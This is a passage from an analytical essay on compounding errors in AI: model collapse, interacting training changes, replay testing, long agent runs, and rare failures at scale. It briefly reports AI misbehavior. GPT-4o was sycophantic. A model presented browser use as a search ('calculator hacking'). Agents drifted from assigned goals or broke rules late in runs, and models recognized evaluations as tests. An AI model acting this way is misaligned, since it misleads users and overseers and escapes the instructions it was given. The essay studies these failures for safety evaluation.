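| Cat | +57% | −38% |
| Lion | +65% | −28% |
| Panda | +42% | −87% |

The percentages are changes in the gap between the two students. For cats, the whole increase under fine-tuning came from the student with reversed labels, which moved further from cats. Magistrali and colleagues ran only two rounds, so the results don't show whether the trait would keep growing. When they instead had the judge write its choice between two lists, its system prompt alone did not transmit the preference.

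Repeated selection has a clearer effect in theory. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyzes models trained on outputs that people picked from an earlier model. The average reward behind those choices rises, and the variation in reward collapses. So if people mostly publish the AI answers they like, later models trained on web pages will move toward those preferences, even if nobody intends it.

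### Replacing and accumulating data

Model collapse occurs when models trained on earlier models' outputs get worse over successive generations. The risk depends heavily on whether each generation's data replaces the earlier data or adds to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases using linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs.

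The first model learns its weights from real data, which contain random noise. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, to produce data for the next model. Let *e*ₙ be the error that the noise in generation *n* would add to the weights of a model trained on that generation's data alone. If the new data replace the old, the whole error carries over:

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + e_n$$

If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so the weights change by

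$$w_n = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The noise in each generation is independent, so the expected squared errors add. If one generation contributes *c*, the model's error after *n* generations is *cn* with replacement. With accumulation it is

$$c\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c$$

With *d* inputs, *T* examples per generation and noise variance σ², *c* is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). Accumulation also gives later models more data, but quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. If a developer replaces all the old data but makes each new dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been, the error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of *n*. In units of *c*, the errors are:

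| Generations | Replacement, same size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models. Replacing the stories with each model's own output raised the loss with each generation, while adding the output to the existing stories kept the loss level or lowered it. In models that generate faces, adding the output only slowed the decline. Later faces lost details such as glasses but still varied in major ways.

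Later work extends the result for regression. *Context Collapse* (2026) allows the inputs to differ between generations and proves that accumulation prevents collapse with probability one. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds a step that selects which input variables to use before fitting the model. Accumulation then prevents collapse only if this step keeps the variables that matter.

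Researchers still disagree about how much accumulating data protects models from collapse in practice. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse, since an error can stay bounded and still be harmful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

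The regression result also assumes that the noise has no consistent direction, which isn't true of a habit like the goblins. Suppose every synthetic dataset shifts the weights by the same amount δ. With accumulation, the equation above gives a total shift of

$$\delta\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The shift is 1.9δ after 10 generations and 4.2δ after 100, compared with 9δ and 99δ under replacement. It keeps growing, though very slowly, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the total. A developer can cap the total shift at δ(1 − α)/α by keeping real data at a fixed share α of every training set. The cap is δ if half the data are real and 9δ if a tenth are.

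### Why testing changes singly isn't enough

An update with ten changes contains 45 pairs of changes and 1,024 possible combinations, counting the one with no changes. Testing each change separately covers only ten of those combinations. Suppose each change adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a bad behavior, and each pair adds another 0.1 when both changes are present. Adding up the single-test results gives an increase of 1, but the full update increases the log-odds by 5.5. A behavior that started at 1% would rise to 71% instead of the predicted 2.7%. The single tests would give the same results if the pairs had no effect, so no analysis of those results can detect the pair effects.

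To measure how two changes interact, a developer needs four models: one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both. If *y* is the log-odds of the behavior in each model, the interaction is

$$y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0$$

A developer who only needs to know whether an update is safe can test only the combination of changes that will ship. If that model misbehaves, the developer can remove one change at a time to help find the cause. In the example, removing any single change lowers the log-odds by 1.0, ten times what that change adds by itself, so the developer can tell that the changes interact.

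In a factorial design, the developer trains several models, each with a different mix of changes, so that each change appears in half of them. With 16 models, the developer can estimate the effect of each change by comparing the eight models that have it with the eight that don't. If training runs vary randomly, these estimates are nearly three times as precise as estimates from one model with the change and one without.

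However, developers can't separate the effect of every change from the effects of pairs with only 16 models. They need at least 56 to estimate a baseline, ten individual effects and 45 pair effects, and a standard design uses 128. That many full training runs would usually cost too much, so they might use smaller models or shorter runs and then confirm the result on the model they plan to release.

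### Replaying real conversations

Testing the combined model still fails if the tests leave out the behavior that changed, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader check. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then search the new answers for known and unknown problems. OpenAI tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

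*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports 13 comparable cases in which the rate of a bad behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. The typical estimate of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

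The method would also have found "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 was released. A model doing this uses a web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. For GPT-5.4, however, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the system generates answers or how tools behave. Across all 20 behaviors they tracked for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change.

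Such a replay might have caught both the sycophancy and the goblins, because it tests all the changes together on ordinary requests. But it regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it could miss sycophancy that builds up over many turns. Someone also has to decide that a pattern found in the replay is a problem. OpenAI had already measured the rise in goblins after GPT-5.1 but did not consider it important.

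### The case for shipping small changes anyway

Developers can't test every combination of changes, and while they wait, the current model keeps faults that an update may fix. Small updates also make problems easier to trace. If a fault appears after an update with ten changes, any one of them or any combination could be the cause, whereas an update with one change leaves only that change to investigate.

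Real use also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's sycophancy within about two days of completing the rollout and could restore the old version in another day. For mild faults, a gradual release with close monitoring may work better than more testing beforehand. This does little to justify risking a fault that could do serious harm in those few days.

Frequent updates can hide a gradual drift. If a behavior initially occurs 1% of the time and each of five updates adds 0.3 to its log-odds, the first update raises the rate to about 1.3%, and all five together raise it to about 4.3%. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one may approve all five. Restoring an old model doesn't remove the newer model's outputs from data already collected to train the next model.

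### When ignoring small training changes is justified

A developer doesn't need to investigate each small training change separately after testing the exact combination that will ship. The tests must cover the behaviors that matter, use measures that don't share the training reward's biases, and compare the new model with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed older version. Any remaining fault should be mild enough to tolerate until the developer can detect it and restore the old model.

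Testing each change separately is enough only if there is good reason to rule out large interactions between the changes, and their combined effect would be harmless even if every uncertain effect were as bad as it plausibly could be.

If a model's outputs will help train its successor, the developer also needs to track traits across generations. The developer can reasonably ignore a small random error when new data are added to the real data rather than replacing them. If the bias is consistent, the developer must either keep a large enough share of real data in the training set to make the total shift harmless, or remove the source of the bias and filter the affected outputs before training the next model.

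## Errors over long agent runs

Errors can also build up within a single run of a finished model. An agent that repairs software or manages a small business may take hundreds of steps, and most steps start from the results of earlier ones. An error rate too low to notice in a single answer can therefore determine whether the whole run succeeds.

### The chance of a flawless run

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the run. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. Setting this to one half and solving for *t* gives the length of run that succeeds half the time:

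$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

An accuracy of 99% gives about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. Users who need a run to succeed more reliably must settle for much shorter ones:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in slides for a 2023 debate at New York University to argue that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has some fixed chance of making an answer unacceptable, the chance that the answer stays acceptable shrinks exponentially with its length. At 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be acceptable 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.

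*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable run ten times as long. Progress on short tasks can therefore seem to slow while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling.

Both conclusions assume that the error rate stays constant throughout the run, that errors are independent of each other, and that the agent never recovers from one. All three assumptions are often false for real agents, and the consequences depend on which one is false.

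### Error rates that rise during a run

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge to test whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Five of the seven Qwen and Gemma models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The experimenters also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This per-turn accuracy also fell as the run went on, so the models weren't just carrying old mistakes forward.

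The decline might have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

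Length alone affected larger models much less. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was error-free, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that past errors have this effect because models are trained to predict likely text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose the error rate at each step is *e* + *cf*, where *e* is the rate with a clean history, *f* is the share of past steps that were wrong and *c* is the strength of self-conditioning. Over a long run, *f* settles at

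$$f = \frac{e}{1-c}$$

If *e* is 1%, the long-run error rate is 2% when *c* is 0.5 and 10% when *c* is 0.9. As *c* approaches 1, a developer can learn almost nothing about a long run from a short test with a clean history.

Models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly. The software also removes their old reasoning from the context, and the new reasoning that Sinha and colleagues read did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns helped, but telling them to check their own work helped only partly.

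Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could execute in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work, and Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including web shopping.

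### Failures that cluster

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) and recorded more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As tasks grew longer, success usually held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for robots and websites, and later for databases and operating systems. If the error rate were constant, success would instead fall by the same proportion with every added step, so the steepest absolute drop would come at the start.

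This suggests that the chance of failure per step rises with the length of the task, perhaps because the agent loses track or because longer tasks require harder planning. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the failed runs, and mistakes in breaking a task into parts were among the main causes. Agreement between the classifier and a person was high, but they checked only 40 runs, so the exact share of failures from each cause is uncertain.

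Failures also cluster in particular runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models manage a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, in runs that could exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) summarizes the results: capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. In one of these, the agent mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

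At the same average error rate, fewer runs contain errors when the errors cluster. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, an error rate of 1% produces about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs are flawless. If they come in bursts of 20, they affect about five runs, and the other 95 are flawless. The agent is then far more reliable than *p*^*t* predicts, but its bad runs are much worse than you would expect from a typical run.

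Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent errors are a "useful null model" rather than an established law. They found no general theory that predicts when a run will fail, but some of the work they reviewed shows that coding agents often exhibit measurable strain before they fail. A developer could use such warning signs to stop a run early, which would be impossible if failures occurred at random.

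### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

An older result from robotics explains how one mistake can lead to many. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Recordings of good drivers contain few views from the edge of the road, because good drivers stay in their lane. If a car trained on these recordings drifts, it enters a situation its training barely covered and is more likely to make another mistake.

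Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a system errs at a rate of ε in situations the expert it imitates would encounter, the expected extra cost of a run of *T* steps can be as high as about ε*T*², where one step costs at most 1. The cost can grow with the square of *T* because a longer run has both more chances for an error and more steps that can be spent off course after one. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, a run of 100 steps contains about 5 bad steps on average, and a run of 200 contains about 19. If the system recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

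This is a worst case, and later work showed ways around it. In DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, the expert labels the right action in situations the system itself gets into. The reward lost to errors then grows only in proportion to *T*, provided an expert could recover from any one mistake with little loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that even plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth when the system trains on the logarithmic loss, which language models use. Summed over a run, this loss limits how far whole trajectories can depart from the expert's, instead of treating each step separately. If the total reward for a run is bounded and the expert's behavior doesn't get harder to learn as runs lengthen, the amount of data needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the run.

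Like DAgger, reinforcement learning helps because the model trains on situations that its own actions produced. An agent trained only on flawless demonstrations gets no examples of recovering from a mistake.

### What recovery changes

Recovery has a larger effect on the simple model than either a changing error rate or clustering. Suppose an agent that is on course makes an error with probability *a* at each step, and an agent that is in error repairs it with probability *r*. If *x* is the probability of being in error at one step, the probability at the next is

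$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-r)\,x + a\,(1-x)$$

The probability *x* that the agent is in error levels off at *a*/(*a* + *r*), where *a* is the error rate per step and *r* is the chance of repair per step. With an error rate of 1% and a 20% chance of repair, this is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. The probability gets most of the way to this level within ten steps and never rises above it, however long the run lasts. Without repair, it would reach 63% after 100 steps and nearly 100% after 1,000.

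| Chance of repair per step | Long-run share of time in error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% |

LeCun's formula still applies to errors that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential email. If 2% of the errors in this example are irreversible, one occurs in 0.02% of steps, and half of all runs have one within about 3,500 steps. Halving the share of irreversible errors doubles that number of steps, as does halving the overall error rate. Reducing the share is often easier, for instance by keeping backups or requiring approval before certain actions.

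An agent also has to notice an error before it can repair it. Wang and colleagues describe agents that issue an invalid command and carry on without noticing that it failed. In one of their database examples, an early table wrongly includes deleted records, so every later calculation that uses the table includes them too. The later steps are all correct in themselves, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the error.

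An agent is much more likely to repair a mistake when it gets feedback from outside the model. Research surveyed by Chen and colleagues found that models don't reliably improve their reasoning just by reviewing it. A failed software test, however, gives an agent definite evidence of a mistake. The repair rate therefore depends on the task as well as the model. It may be high for an agent writing code with good tests, but an agent drafting a business strategy may learn of its mistake months later or never.

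### A million steps without an error

A developer can also reduce errors by having a model attempt each step several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied this method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Without any correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to complete it half the time.

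Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the strategy and the current position but not the long history of earlier moves. They repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If each attempt is right with probability *p* and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to lead by *k* votes with probability

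$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of 1% per attempt, the full puzzle would go as follows:

| Lead required | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 10,486 | Practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 107 | Practically 0% |
| 3 votes | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 0.011 | 98.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99, and reaching a lead of four takes only about four attempts per move. The actual model erred less often than assumed here, and a lead of three was enough to complete every move correctly.

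Voting works only if errors are largely independent between attempts. Suppose the model prefers the same wrong move 60% of the time in one position. Voting until one move leads by four votes then picks the right move only 16% of the time, and requiring a lead of eight lowers that to 4%. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts but makes a consistent error more certain. Over a million moves, even one such position would probably ruin the run. Meyerson and colleagues therefore also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these tended to come from confused reasoning that could produce the same mistake repeatedly.

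Their result shows that a language model's errors need not overwhelm it on a long task. But the puzzle has exactly one right move at each step, which makes votes easy to count, and a known strategy, so the model never had to plan. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting brought only marginal gains on their addition task. In open-ended work, it is often unclear where one step ends, and two good answers may look quite different.

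### What METR's time horizons imply

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task, has the agent attempt the task several times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

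If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, each horizon would imply a particular rate:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied failures per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Not given here | 0.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 0.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 0.10% |

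The figures for the two Claude models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Newer models are stronger, but METR's tasks can no longer measure them well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found continued exponential progress on some abilities, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

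Agents that can complete tasks of several hours probably make mistakes fairly often and fix most of them. METR's example of a typical task of this length is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that never repaired a mistake would need an error rate near one in a thousand to get through the hundreds of decisions involved. A longer time horizon can therefore reflect better repair as much as fewer errors. This is an inference, since the success rates don't record how many mistakes an agent made.

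The shape of the curve is also inconsistent with a constant failure rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% time horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and more reliable on long ones. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, the type of curve METR uses predicts a success rate of about 24%, compared with 6% for a constant failure rate.

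Recovery could flatten the curve in this way, but so could differences between tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all succeed only 1.6% of the time. So most failures at this length come from something about the task that makes the agent fail every time, and running the agent again wouldn't help.

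Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. This is further evidence that the number of steps is only part of what makes a task hard. The time horizon estimates also depend on how well METR measured the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the rate of progress.

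Performance on real work may be much worse than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates from company data that the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, whereas an extrapolation of METR's trend gives 26.7 hours. The two figures cover different kinds of task. If a fifth of real requests fail because they are unclear or impossible, the 80% horizon will be close to zero, however well an agent handles long tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply a benchmark's failure rate to a messier job.

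### Drift in goals and constraints

An agent can carry out every step competently and still end up doing something it was told not to do. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents in a simulated trading job an explicit goal, then pressured them toward competing ones. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context, which resembles self-conditioning. After an agent has spent a long time on a side task, its context is full of actions serving that task, so repeating the pattern means continuing the side task.

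An agent can also lose an instruction altogether. When a run outgrows the context window, the software often compresses the history into a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026), a study described by Chen and colleagues, found that this can silently erase safety constraints. A summary that keeps what is useful for the current work can easily leave out a rule that hasn't come up yet.

LeCun's assumption of no recovery fits context compression well, because an agent can't restore a rule that is no longer anywhere in its context. If each compression has a 95% chance of keeping a rule, the rule has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 compressions. Developers can prevent this loss by storing the rules separately and reinserting them after each compression.

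Reinserting the rules doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them. Wang and colleagues describe an email agent that was told at the start never to answer requests from outside the organization. After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it answered a polite request from outside, though the instruction was still in its context. In another example, an agent repeatedly refused a request, then gave in under sustained emotional pressure. Both agents would have passed a test that makes the request only once, at the start of a conversation.

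A test that scores only the finished task can also miss drift. The email agent may have done its routine work perfectly even if it stopped following its rules, so an evaluator has to test separately whether it follows them late in a run and when doing so is inconvenient.

### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can reach another looking like a reliable fact. Whether it spreads depends on how many agents read it and how readily they accept it. If five agents read each faulty message and each has a 10% chance of repeating the fault in a message of its own, one fault leads to an average of 0.5 new ones, and the chain dies out after an average of two faulty messages, including the original. If the chance is 30%, each fault leads to an average of 1.5 new ones, and the tenth round contains about 58. A modest change in how carefully agents check each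 other can therefore determine whether an error dies out or keeps spreading.

A loop between agents can keep an error going indefinitely. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which people got two agents to relay messages to each other. Each message was a reasonable reply to the one before, but the exchange went on without end because neither agent had a rule for when to stop.

Adding agents to check each other's work helps only if they fail in different ways. Chen and colleagues review a mathematical analysis in which agents assigned different roles act almost identically, because their shared training outweighs brief role instructions. A reviewer agent that is a copy of the author agent may therefore approve the author's mistakes. They also cover a study in which a group of three different monitors detected misbehavior 2.4 times as well as three copies of one monitor, using the same amount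 of computation.

Well-designed teams of agents can also stop errors. Chen and colleagues describe a medical system that sends each case to one of several levels of oversight. Its lower levels caught up to 24% of individual agents' errors, and removing those levels reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tested.

### Noise or a consistent bias

Voting, repetition and independent checks all work better against random errors than against consistent ones, so it matters which kind long runs produce. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models many times on the same questions and split the error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. In its most familiar form, the split is

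$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Here, "incoherence" means the share of error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0, and one whose answers vary but are right on average has an incoherence of 1.

On science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, incoherence rose as models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often just as incoherent as smaller models, or more so. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

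If errors were independent and simply added up, incoherence would fall as runs got longer. Suppose that 99% of the squared error in a single step is noise and 1% is a consistent bias. Over *n* steps, the noise grows in proportion to *n* and the squared bias in proportion to *n*², so after 99 steps they are equal. Incoherence rose instead, which suggests that early random differences send runs down different paths, much as some Vending-Bench runs go wrong while others from the same model do well.

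Incoherence is a limited measure of danger because it is a ratio. If a larger model cuts its squared bias from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05, its incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though both kinds of error have fallen. A rise in incoherence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is becoming more erratic in absolute terms, and a low share of bias can still be a large amount if the total error is large.

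The result is also weak evidence about deliberate misbehavior, because most of the errors were ordinary mistakes on hard questions. An agent that consistently pursued a harmful goal could take a different route to it in each run. A measure that compares the agent's actions would count much of this as variance, even if the outcome was always the same. The findings give good reason to expect many random failures in long runs, but they don't justify assuming that the remaining bias is harmless.

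### When ignoring small errors in a long run is justified

For short runs, a developer can get an upper limit on the chance of any error by multiplying the number of steps by the error rate per step. The limit holds even if errors are correlated, so 50 steps at 0.01% carry a risk of at most 0.5%. The developer must measure the error rate on steps from the middle and end of real runs, because a test with a history without errors can miss self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely.

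In longer runs, some errors are almost certain, and ignoring them is reasonable only if the agent or its software reliably detects and repairs them. Even then, the number of steps multiplied by the rate of irreversible errors per step must be small. Repeating each step and taking the most common answer is a good substitute for repair when each step has a checkable answer and the model doesn't tend to get particular steps wrong.

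The developer should confirm this on complete runs at least as long as those in actual use, and look at the worst runs as well as the average. Instructions that must hold throughout need separate tests late in the run, after the software has compressed the history. If agents pass work to each other, the tests must cover the whole group, and at least one check should come from something that doesn't share the agents' errors, such as a software test, a different model or a person.

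## Rare behaviors at the scale of deployment

An error rate that is harmless in one run can produce many failures across a deployment. Suppose a behavior has a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring in each answer. A developer who tests 10,000 answers will almost certainly not see it, but a billion answers will contain about 100 cases. People already send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

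The 100 is an expected count, the number of queries *n* multiplied by the probability *p*. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If the expected number of failures is 1, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and if the expected number is 3, the chance is 95%. At a failure rate of one in ten million queries, a clinic that sends 1,000 queries a month would have a failure about once every 830 years on average, while a service that answers a billion queries a day would have one about every 15 minutes.

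### What a clean test rules out

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Events in a billion queries |
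|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show that. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which most safety tests aren't. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations comes closer, and models are less likely to recognize the replays as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real use.

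Replaying conversations is still sampling, so a million replays would miss a one-in-ten-million failure about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT, but their prediction covered only behaviors with a rate of at least about 0.003%, or 30,000 in a billion. They suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling. Replaying wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a new tool or ability, because the old conversations never involved it.

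### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by using its elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a harmful answer. A query that produces a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts, so this probability can show a risk of failure even if no answer in the test was harmful.

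They forecast three kinds of risk for a deployment of *n* queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once.

With elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the aggregate risk is

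$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

It can be high when the worst-query risk is tiny. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each have an aggregate risk of 63%.

The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*,

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

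Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line. They estimate *c* and *k* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to the size of the deployment. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in *n* then shrinks the exponent in this probability by a third. The worst query's forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

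To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes only one pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large, although most of the probabilities were tiny.

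Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts for deployments of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

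These deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests, and real ones can be far larger. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it.

### When the forecast is too low

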